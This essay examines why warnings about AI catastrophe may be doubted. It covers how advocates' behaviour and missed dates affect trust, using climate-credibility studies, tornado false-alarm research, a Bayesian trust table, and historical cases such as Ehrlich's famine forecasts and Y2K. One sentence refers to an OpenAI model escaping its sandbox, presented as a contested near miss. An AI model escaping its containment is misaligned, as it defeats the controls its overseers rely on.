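Some listeners doubt the warnings because of how the people giving them behave. Wennerberg (2026) made this objection in a November essay, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had just written that there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI would kill or enslave people, or otherwise end normal life, within a year. Wennerberg complained that this estimate appeared in a long post full of careful qualifications, and that Hubinger had reported the possibility of extinction in the tone of "a fun little factoid". Wennerberg wrote that most people who expected such a thing would be out of their minds with fear,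 but these people made charts or took jobs at the companies building the technology.

Wennerberg contrasted the researchers with Stop AI, a protest group whose members have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. People may call the protesters mad, but nobody doubts that they mean it. Wennerberg did not accuse the researchers of lying either. On this account, they believe that a serious danger calls for a cool head, and they don't realize how strange their calm looks to everyone else.

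The objection is weaker against people who give modest probabilities. Someone who believes Hubinger's figure still has good reason to save for retirement. Even Shlegeris's estimate leaves an 80% chance that life will not be upended within a year. People with a serious illness often live with worse odds and still go to work. But Coxon's statement that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade included no probability, and listeners who take it to mean that AI probably will are bound to find calm behavior baffling.

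It is harder to explain why someone who fears AI would help build it. Safety researchers at AI companies usually answer that others would build it anyway, and that it is better to have careful people involved. The position is coherent, and some of them may be right. But someone who only wanted the salary would give the same answer, so it does little to persuade a suspicious listener.

Wennerberg found a similar tension in what the AI Futures Project asks for. The group prefers a plan in which humanity delays superintelligence until about 2040 and then builds it, and it considers giving up superintelligence altogether unrealistic. This suggested to Wennerberg that the group's members find the apocalypse exciting. A more ordinary explanation is that they think a delay is achievable but a permanent ban is not.

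### Whether advocates' behavior changes their credibility

Climate researchers face the same objection when they fly to conferences on global warming. In two large online surveys, Attari, Krantz and Weber found that Americans were more likely to follow advice on saving energy from researchers who kept their own carbon footprints small (*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, 2016, as reported in Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible*, 2016).

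A later study by Attari and colleagues extended this finding to government policy, so it isn't limited to speakers who ask others to change personal habits they won't change themselves. Indiana University's *Study shows individual climate action boosts systemic change* (2019) reports that they presented 3,600 participants with one of six policy proposals. The researcher's footprint affected their credibility and people's support for the policy. In a second study, researchers who had since reduced their footprints recovered much of the credibility they had lost.

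AI has no exact equivalent of a carbon footprint. A forecaster who calls for a treaty is not ignoring their own advice, because nobody can sign a treaty alone. The closest parallel is someone who says nobody should build superintelligence while working for a company that is trying to build it. If the climate results carry over, such people lose credibility and also reduce support for the policies they recommend. They could regain some credibility by leaving, as Hinton did, though safety researchers who leave can no longer influence the company from inside.

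Protesting to prove one's sincerity appears to achieve less than Wennerberg's comparison suggests. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) had 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest, which was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that led to arrests. A fictional environmental scientist endorsed the protest, joined it or did not appear in the story. As Dablander and colleagues had predicted, joining did not reduce the scientist's credibility. But it also did not turn people against oil and gas drilling or win support for the activists. In an earlier study by Friedman, which they describe, participants saw a greater risk to humanity when a scientist broke the law in protest than when the scientist only urged people to act. That study used a convenience sample of undergraduates, so the newer result deserves more weight.

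Scientists can still lose some trust by advocating certain policies. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, notes that scientists can generally support popular measures, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, without losing credibility, but that this is not true of every proposal. An AI researcher would probably lose less trust by calling for safety testing than by calling for the industry to be shut down, even if a shutdown fits better with expecting a catastrophe.

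There is less evidence about tone, which bothered Wennerberg most. *Narratives of hope and concern?*, a study of climate scientists' communication, points out that researchers know more about the effects of advocacy than about the effects of scientists expressing their personal feelings. A visibly frightened researcher might seem more sincere but less competent, since people expect experts to be composed. A calm one might seem less sincere. An advocate could try to avoid both problems by stating the probability plainly, admitting to being afraid, and explaining why they still go to work.

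## What a missed date does to trust

When the date in a warning passes, listeners can judge the speaker by whether the prediction came true, as well as by manner and motive. If nothing has happened, some of them will take the next warning less seriously. Researchers call this the false-alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect. Many weather forecasters worry about it, but studies of real warnings have produced conflicting results on whether it exists.

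A missed date reduces trust through several steps, and the process can stop at any of them. Someone hears a warning, later notices that the event did not happen, forms a view about why, and responds differently to the next warning. A person who has forgotten the date won't hold it against the speaker. One who remembers may attribute the missed date to luck, poor forecasting or dishonesty, and luck is no reason to ignore the next warning. Even people who trust the speaker less may still act if the precaution is easy and the harm would be terrible.

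### How much trust one miss should cost

Bayes' rule shows how far a reasonable listener's trust should fall. Suppose a listener is 50% sure that an advocate is reliable, meaning that the advocate's probabilities deserve to be taken at face value. If the advocate is unreliable, the listener expects no catastrophe by the date with probability 0.98. The listener hears "a 40% chance by 2027", and 2027 ends without a catastrophe. If the advocate is reliable, the probability of that outcome was 0.60. The listener's trust should now be:

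(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.38

Trust falls from 50% to about 38%. If the listener had heard "95% certain", the 0.60 in the formula would become 0.05, and trust would fall to about 5%.

The loss of trust depends on how confident the forecast sounded to the audience, even if the forecaster wrote something more cautious. The invented forecaster in the first section gave a 17% chance by the end of 2028 and lost only about four points of trust when the year passed. If a headline turns that forecast into "AI will take every desk job by 2028", a reader may hear near certainty, and trust in the same forecaster drops to 5%. Pointing out in 2029 that the original document said 17% will sound like an excuse. Sah and colleagues likewise found that confidence hurts advisers who turn out to be wrong.

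Lower trust should also weaken the next warning, but often by less than one might expect. Suppose the advocate again gives a 40% chance, this time for the following three years. The listener, who still puts the chance at only 2% if the advocate is unreliable, should now estimate about 16%, compared with 21% after the first warning. A 16% chance of catastrophe is still a strong reason to take precautions. If both warnings had given a 95% chance, the listener's estimate would fall from almost 50% to about 7%.

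### Repeated misses, progress and prevention

Each missed date should lower trust further. The table shows how much trust should remain if the advocate keeps issuing warnings with the same confidence, each for a new period, and nothing happens. It starts from 50% and makes the same assumptions as before.

| Chance the listener heard each time | Trust after one miss | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
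| 10% | 48% | 46% | 44% |
| 40% | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| 70% | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

An advocate would need to miss about six predictions made with 40% confidence to lose as much trust as they would by missing one made with 95% confidence. But audiences may not judge each advocate separately. If three advocates have each missed once, listeners may see one movement that has missed three times. That is fair only to the extent that the three relied on the same reasoning.

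Visible progress toward the danger can offset a missed date. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI can do many of the things the advocate said it would do before becoming dangerous, and that the listener considers such progress twice as likely if the advocate is reliable as if the advocate is not. Trust then ends at about 55% after the 40% warning, higher than where it began, but recovers to only about 9% after the 95% warning.

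Rapid AI progress makes the warnings more credible only to listeners who doubted that AI would become so capable. For those who accepted that it would but doubted it would do much harm, each powerful new system that harms nobody is further evidence against the warning. The same year of rapid progress could therefore raise one listener's trust and lower another's.

A warning may also have helped prevent the catastrophe. If the listener believes that new precautions cut the risk from 40% to 20%, a 2027 without a catastrophe should lower trust only to about 45%. But any advocate can say after an uneventful year that the warning worked, so a suspicious listener will want to know which measure stopped which danger.

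### What people do after tornado warnings

The best field evidence comes from the United States, where about three quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Forecasters could issue fewer warnings, but then they would miss more tornadoes.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different shares of false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, even after the economists accounted for tornado strength and how much notice people had. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio went with 12–29% more expected deaths. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims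 had heard a warning and ignored it.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within weeks so that people still remembered what they had done. In counties with more false alarms, fewer people had protected themselves. The researchers estimated that when the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower.

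Trainor and colleagues were right to urge caution. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part. The interviews came from just 17 places, so some other feature of the places with many false alarms could explain the result. How common people thought false alarms were did not predict what they did. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although in most of these areas more than half of all warnings had been false. People who do not notice false alarms seem unlikely to learn from them to ignore warnings, though perhaps they form a habit of staying put without keeping count.

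The largest of these surveys found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising by about 1% for each additional percentage point in their estimate. People who pay close attention to the weather may be more likely both to notice false alarms and to take shelter.

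These people also underestimated how often warnings were false. On average they guessed 39%, when the true figure in their counties was about 87%. Around 30% of them lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. So Lim and colleagues had few people from places with accurate warnings for comparison, and could have missed an effect that a wider range of places would reveal.

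When asked about false alarms, about 58% of people said one would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 44% said it would make them more critical. People mostly felt relief and gratitude, and were no angrier after a false alarm than during a warning. People who feared an AI catastrophe might also be relieved when a predicted year passes without one. But those who never believed the prediction have nothing to be relieved about, and are the most likely to mock it.

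### Luck, error or lies

Trainor and colleagues also asked people what a false alarm is, and many brought up blame unprompted. About 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that didn't happen, such as when a funnel cloud never reached the ground. Another 35% described an unjustified warning. Some of these people blamed an honest mistake, but others thought the forecasters had deceived them, and one said "they lied to us".

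AI risk advocates can expect the same division when a predicted date passes. But in the tornado study, people with the harsher view were no less likely than others to act on a warning. They may have distrusted the forecasters but still not wanted to risk their lives.

Explaining a false alarm afterward might persuade more people to forgive it. The National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning has proved false, or why. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends that agencies be transparent, to reduce skepticism and build trust in the message and its source. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites research on car warning systems that linked tolerance of false alarms to the ability to recognize their cause. An AI risk advocate can similarly help listeners recognize the cause of a missed date by naming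 the assumption that failed, such as how quickly AI would start to improve itself.

### False alarms in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can control how many false alarms each person gets, so differences between counties can't distort the result. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran a long series of such experiments, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), in which people waited for an electric shock. In one, three successive warnings preceded the shock, and people had three minutes to protect themselves. Breznitz had already noticed that most people who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. If people respond to AI warnings the same way, many will decide whether to take a new one seriously before hearing the evidence for it, and their memory of the last one will strongly influence that decision.

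LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect with a decision closer to ordinary life. They had 354 students decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computerized aid advised some participants to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 10%, and others only when the chance was higher. The lower threshold produced more false alarms but fewer missed frosts. The table draws on the fuller account in LeClerc's dissertation. A compliance score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference to what people did.

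| Lowest chance of frost at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Trust (1–6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

People had the least trust in the frost-warning aid that gave the most false alarms. But they also stopped following the aid that gave the fewest, probably because it had missed 11 of 18 frosts. Lim and colleagues report that an earlier survey also found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service. An AI risk advocate who waits until a catastrophe is nearly certain will rarely raise a false alarm, but may fail to warn people of a real catastrophe.

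The researchers described the false-alarm effect in this experiment as moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Half of the participants who got advice also saw the probability of frost, and seeing it helped more than reducing false alarms did. Among people whose aid used the 20% threshold, those who saw the probability followed the advice more closely and made better decisions. Raising the threshold to 30%, which cut the share of false alarms from 64% to 60%, made no significant difference to either. But that cut was small, and a larger one might have done more.

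Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, came closest to testing the lesson from Bayes' rule. In their first study, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss in each round, some saw only a recommendation, and others saw both or neither. When paying cost 75 tokens, people without a forecast usually took the risk, much as governments tend not to act unless someone persuades them. When the forecast implied that they should pay, people who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, and those who saw only the recommendation paid 62% of the time.

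As the false alarms piled up, people became less willing to follow a forecast that told them to change course. This happened with forecasts that gave a probability, but more with those that gave only a recommendation. Bolton and Katok suggest that forecasts lose credibility when they sound more certain than the event is. In a second study, they explained to some participants how they had worked out the recommendation, but found little evidence that this could replace giving the probability. So a campaigner who tells people to treat 2028 as the deadline, and adds that experts have weighed the odds, may lose more trust after a miss than one who states the odds.

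When flat recommendations told people to do what they would have done anyway, people followed them 86–87% of the time, compared with 78–81% for probabilities. This advantage is of little use to AI risk advocates, who rarely recommend that governments carry on as before.

Later studies have mostly found that false alarms have some effect. In an online experiment published in 2023, people who had received many false alarms invested less in protection when the next weather warning came. In field experiments with a fire-warning app, false alarms reduced people's trust in the app and their intention to use it. A study of flood warnings found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues found for tornadoes. The effect in the flood study was weaker among people who felt positive about false alarms.

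The experiments show that false alarms can reduce trust and action, but the field studies leave it uncertain how often this happens in practice. The effects may be clearer in the laboratory partly because participants learn right after each round whether the forecast was correct.

### How AI differs from the weather

People soon learn whether a tornado warning was right. In 2015 they had an average of eight minutes' notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Someone in a tornado-prone county may hear several warnings a year for decades, some of them followed by a tornado. It can take years to learn that a dated AI warning was wrong, and few people have issued enough of them to have a track record. One missed date may therefore be most of what the public knows about a forecaster.

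A forecaster who warns of human extinction can't regain trust by being right about extinction. In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, a computer simulation of flood warnings, the public's trust depends on the warning system's recent successes as well as its failures, so a correct warning can repair the damage from a false one. An AI risk advocate could regain trust this way only by also predicting smaller things that people would live to see, such as a particular kind of accident or a new AI ability.

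A closer comparison is Carnation, Washington, a town downstream from a 200-foot dam. Nautilus reported that the town's dam-failure siren gave eight false alarms in four years. A crew working on the system set off the first by accident, and it lasted more than 40 minutes. The false alarms left residents stressed and anxious, so repeated warnings of a disaster that never comes do not necessarily make people indifferent. Unlike a faulty siren, however, a missed AI date reflects on the forecaster's judgment of AI.

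Heeding an AI warning can also require a bigger sacrifice than a few minutes in a basement. Someone who gave up a career or stopped saving for retirement because of a predicted date has a real grievance when that date passes. But a large sacrifice doesn't always lead to a false-alarm effect. Leaving home ahead of a hurricane is expensive and tiring, yet LeClerc cites an analysis suggesting that most people who have evacuated unnecessarily will evacuate again.

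People also tend to forget false tornado alarms, judging by how poorly they estimate how many there have been. AI risk advocates can't count on people forgetting missed predictions, because their opponents have a strong incentive to save the most confident version of a prediction and republish it on the day it expires, even if the forecaster revised it long before, as the AI Futures Project did with its forecasts.

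People can usually find out whether a tornado struck, but they may never agree on whether an AI warning came true. A scenario can be right about the technology but wrong about the disaster. An advocate might call the OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox a near miss, while a critic might call it an ordinary security failure that was fixed. Listeners who already trust the advocate will probably lean toward the first description. Trainor and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false tornado alarms were rarer, whatever the true rate. If a missed AI date works the same way, advocates will lose little credibility with their supporters and a good deal with people who already doubted them.

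## Past forecasts of catastrophe and what they cost

Experiments on false alarms usually end within hours, but some famous forecasts of catastrophe are more than 50 years old, which is long enough to see how a missed date affected the forecaster's career and the cause the forecaster was promoting. Historical cases are harder to interpret, though, because we can't observe what would have happened without the forecast. People also remember extreme forecasts better than cautious ones.

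### Famine in the 1970s

In May 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*, in which he argued that the world's population was outgrowing its food supply. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote the first draft in about three weeks, hoping to influence that year's presidential election. Few newspapers covered the book, and it became a best seller only after Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* in February 1970.

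Ehrlich was willing to name dates, both in the book and in public:

| Year | Forecast | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Hundreds of millions of people will starve to death | The 1970s | Four to five million starved, mostly because of war |
| 1969 | Even money that England will not exist | 2000 | England still exists |
| 1970 | An "utter breakdown" in the planet's capacity to support humanity | Within 15 years | The population kept growing, and hunger became less common |

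New varieties of wheat and rice, along with fertilizer and pesticides, raised harvests enough to prevent the famines Ehrlich feared. But many respected people had shared his fear. Kovarik (2026) points out in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on the new crops, agreed with Ehrlich that they offered only a temporary reprieve.

Ehrlich later complained that people quoted his scenarios as if they were predictions. The book called them "just possibilities", but he often dropped this caveat when he spoke in public. In old age he said that, given the chance, he would leave the scenarios out. *AI 2027* also risks having its scenario quoted as a prediction.

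Even a sympathetic writer can leave out the odds a forecaster gave. Ehrlich's "even money" meant a 50% chance, but Kovarik's obituary reports only that the Ehrlichs contended England "will not exist in the year 2000".

### The bet with Julian Simon

The remark about England caught the attention of Julian Simon, an economist who believed that human ingenuity would make resources more abundant. He challenged Ehrlich to bet on the price of raw materials instead. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay if they cost less. The price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

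Simon won the bet partly by luck. Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, a review of the historian Paul Sabin's book on the bet, cites research showing that Ehrlich would have won in 63% of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Metal prices are also a poor guide to whether people will starve. Even so, a long article in the New York Times Magazine cast Simon as the hero and Ehrlich as the villain. An AI forecaster could likewise publicly win or lose a bet on a benchmark score whether or not they were right about the danger.

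### Who paid for Ehrlich's mistake

Ehrlich himself lost very little standing among scientists. He and Anne won more than a million dollars in prizes during the 1990s, while Simon's salary fell behind inflation. Holdren became President Obama's science adviser in 2009. Econlib (2014), a site that favors free markets, wrote that few people "have done so well by being so wrong". Simon complained that after 25 years of being wrong the doomsayers' "credibility and influence waxes even greater".

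Critics still held Ehrlich's forecasts against him when he died in March 2026. The libertarian magazine Reason published *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). In November a leading scientific journal, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, published a tribute that called him a visionary and put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that a scientific journal should have dealt seriously with predictions that events had disproved. Rotter (2026), writing for a website that disputes mainstream climate science, complained in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human* that in 25 years Ehrlich had never said he was wrong and thanked God that he was. Ehrlich had instead said in 2009 that the book was "way too optimistic".

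An admission might not have satisfied such critics. But a forecaster who admits nothing makes it easier to suspect dishonesty.

The campaign to limit population growth fared worse than Ehrlich did. Publishers Weekly's *The Bet* notes that President Carter's administration leaned toward Ehrlich's view, while Ronald Reagan's view matched Simon's. According to Washington Examiner's *Remember the Future?*, the conservative Heritage Foundation began to sponsor Simon, and institutions such as the World Bank moved their forecasts closer to his. In 1984 the Reagan administration told a United Nations conference that population growth was in itself neutral. The New York Review of Books explained that if rapid growth does people no harm, the main reason for a population policy disappears. By 2013, when Sabin's book came out, overpopulation had nearly vanished from public debate.

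Ehrlich's missed dates were only one reason the population control movement declined. Birth rates were falling anyway, and voters had elected Reagan for reasons other than Ehrlich's book about famine. The movement had also damaged itself by supporting coercion. *Birth Control*, a New York Sun review of a history of population control, describes how slowly the movement came to recognize the importance of women's freedom.

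Coercive sterilization was a much greater cost than any loss of credibility. Between 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilized more than 8 million people, and many states required sterilization for access to water, electricity or ration cards. Ehrlich did not cause this alone, since President Johnson had already withheld wheat from India in 1966 until it adopted a family planning program. Ehrlich said he had never advocated the brutality, and the group Population Connection recalls his defense that he issued the warnings to prevent something horrific. But the fear of imminent famine made harsh measures easier to justify. A mistaken forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive could likewise make emergency powers easier to justify.

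### The year 2000 bug

The date of the year 2000 problem, or Y2K bug, was known in advance. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000, many computers would treat the year as 1900. People disagreed only about how bad the consequences would be. Some expected planes to crash and power grids to fail.

Programmers had been working on the Y2K bug for years before the public became alarmed. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. A center backed by the United Nations tracked each country's progress, and American and Russian officers worked together so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for a missile attack. Only minor faults appeared on January 1, 2000.

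When the Y2K bug caused few serious problems, many people concluded that the experts had panicked over nothing. Programmers replied that nothing happened because they had fixed the bug. Skeptics pointed to countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less and also had few serious problems. That suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, perhaps on equipment such as photocopiers rather than on bank systems, where repairs may have been essential. However, countries that started late could use software that others had already repaired, and some relied less on computers.

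Y2K is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get credit for preventing a catastrophe. The programmers who fixed the bug could point to the faulty code and explain what it would have done, but Y2K still became shorthand for a false alarm. AI risk advocates would find it much harder to show that a particular law had prevented a particular disaster. Bloomberg and the Guardian have already published articles asking whether fear of AI is the next Y2K.

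Losing credibility did little harm to the programmers who had warned about Y2K, because they had nothing left to warn about. AI risk advocates will probably still need people to listen after their first predicted date passes. They also can't reassure the public as governments did in late 1999. Officials were then fairly confident that the date would pass safely because everyone knew how to fix the code, but no one has an equivalent fix for superintelligent AI.

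### Twelve years to save the climate

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported on what it would take to limit global warming to 1.5°C. In most scenarios that met this limit, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Newspapers turned this into "12 years" to prevent a catastrophe. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a new member of Congress, said the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. She later said nobody should have taken her literally.

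The IPCC described what had to happen by 2030 to meet a particular target. Newspapers presented that date as a deadline for avoiding catastrophe, and Ocasio-Cortez's version sounded like a date for the catastrophe itself. Climate damage increases with each fraction of a degree of warming, so there is no scientific basis for treating 2030 as a sudden threshold. Global emissions are now higher than in 2010, so governments will almost certainly miss the target, but the world will not end in 2030.

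In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues argued that the IPCC should openly challenge climate deadlines. They worried that people would hear repeated deadlines as crying wolf, or would decide after one passed that it was too late to act. A deadline could also make people more willing to accept risky emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the planet to cool it.

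Some climate deadlines have already expired. In March 2009 Prince Charles, now King Charles III, said that the world had 100 months to avoid irreversible damage, a period that ended in July 2017. In 2019 he said that the next 18 months would be decisive. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe, 48 of which had expired by the end of 2020. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters did, and forecasts that mentioned it were less visible online.

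The forecasts that people are most likely to see may also damage trust the most when they fail. But more cautious forecasts may have reached fewer people for reasons other than their caution, since a prince gets more coverage than a climate modeler whatever either says about uncertainty.

Rode and Fischbeck also suggest that scientists who try to appear unanimous make the catastrophe seem more serious but may undermine their own credibility. This is hard to reconcile with Gustafson and Rice's finding that disagreement among experts never helped a message. Readers may prefer agreement when they first hear a forecast, but if scientists all backed a forecast that fails, none of them can say they doubted it.

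Opponents of climate regulation collect failed environmental predictions. In 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most such regulation, published a list covering 50 years that included several of Ehrlich's. Climate scientists thus lose credibility because Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist, made wrong forecasts about food. In an interview with Remapping Debate, Sabin said that climate politics had become stuck in the "rut" of Ehrlich and Simon's bet.

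The expired deadlines have not stopped climate policy, however. Britain wrote its net-zero emissions target into law in June 2019, less than two years after Prince Charles's 100 months ran out. People who accept that the climate is warming can see it happening, so their belief doesn't depend on any one speaker's deadline. If AI causes increasingly serious accidents, advocates may likewise keep their credibility after missed deadlines.

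### Machines that would think by 1985

Early AI researchers also made forecasts that proved too optimistic, although they were predicting benefits rather than catastrophe. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

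Critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used these forecasts to argue that AI researchers had deceived themselves. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and Britain withdrew support from most of its AI research. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s. Researchers call such periods of reduced funding AI winters.

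The forecasts were only partly to blame for the funding cuts. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose, which would have hurt AI laboratories whatever their leaders had predicted. Funding returned in the early 1980s, when companies found uses for programs that imitated experts' decisions.

As with Ehrlich, the field suffered more than the forecasters. Simon received the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 1975, two years after Lighthill's report. Funding agencies had reason to be harsher than the public because they could check whether researchers had delivered what the agencies paid for. AI safety organizations also depend on funders, and those who give because they expect dangerous AI soon may lose patience before the public does.

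Simon and Minsky were wrong about when machines would do these things, but they were right that machines would eventually do one of them, beat the best chess players. The missed date did not justify concluding in 1985 that this would never happen.

### The repeal of net neutrality

Some people seem to face no consequences for failed predictions. In an online discussion about whether AI risk advocates were crying wolf, one participant gave the example of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Opponents of the US Federal Communications Commission's December 2017 vote to repeal the rule predicted disaster. Senate Democrats, for instance, warned on social media that people would get the internet one word at a time. The participant considered such predictions almost entirely false, but had never seen the people who made them suffer for it or change their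 minds.

This is one person's impression, and supporters of the rule dispute that the predictions failed. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, which may have restrained the companies. Still, the predictions do not seem to have hurt the rule's supporters politically. Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman who led the repeal, mocked the predictions, yet the commission restored the rule in April 2024, after Democrats regained a majority on it. A court struck the rule down in January 2025 on the unrelated ground that the commission lacked the authority to impose it.

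The issue was partisan, and few voters change parties because a prediction about download speeds was wrong. Nobody had given up anything because of the warning, either. If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, missed dates may similarly do little harm to advocates' credibility among supporters, but advocates would then have trouble persuading anyone else.

Another participant pointed out that people still take campaigners against nuclear weapons seriously, although the nuclear war they have warned about since the 1960s has not happened. These campaigners mostly describe a continuing danger without giving a date. Even the Doomsday Clock, which a group of scientists sets to minutes before midnight to show how close the world is to catastrophe, does not give a year.

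### What believers do when a date passes

The best-known study of how believers react to a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails*, which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter published in 1956. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said that aliens had told her a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954. Flying saucers were to rescue the faithful beforehand. Neither the saucers nor the flood came, and Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, believers who had previously avoided publicity began to seek converts. The case became a classic illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

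Critics of AI risk advocates sometimes cite *When Prophecy Fails* to predict that missed dates will only make the advocates more fervent. But *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) argues that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his coauthors knew it. Kelly drew on Festinger's private papers, which the University of Michigan unsealed in early 2025.

The group had sought converts for months before the date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead sent announcements to publishers, and a UFO magazine printed them. The psychologists classified similar events differently. A salesman of cemetery plots called in early December and spent over an hour hearing about the flood, but they treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. They presented a similar lecture to an Air Force sergeant on December 18, after a first rescue had failed to arrive, as an example of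 vigorous recruiting.

The researchers also influenced what they were studying. The group believed Riecken had a special spiritual status, and he encouraged the belief. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin produced the message about the canceled flood only after he returned and declared that his doubts were gone. In 1955 she told a magazine that she had not really expected a spaceship to pick her up, and the group dissolved. Kelly also cites studies of other religious groups in which recruiting fell after a failed prophecy.

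Kelly relies partly on silence, such as the fact that Martin's later teachings don't mention the flood, but people can keep a belief they no longer mention. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas said Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the failure. He also thought the book's flaws did less damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance than Kelly believed. Other evidence supports the theory, including many laboratory experiments.

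The case therefore gives little reason to expect AI risk advocates to become more fervent after a missed date. Gulyas's point suggests they might instead give up the date but keep the belief behind it, which would be reasonable unless they had been certain of the date.

### Whether past failures count against AI warnings

Some people argue that since past doomsayers were wrong, those who warn about AI are wrong too. At a conference in late 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) only implies the comparison, by mentioning today's "hyperbolic anxieties" about AI alongside the physicist Heinz von Foerster's calculation that the human population would grow toward infinity by that date.

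In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, examined the argument from past false alarms after someone pointed out that people once feared coffee. One mistaken fear proves almost nothing, because everyone knows that some fears are mistaken. The coffee example might remind people of many other false alarms, but they could as easily list dangers the world took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. To draw a general rule from such examples, a critic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thought nobody had done so.

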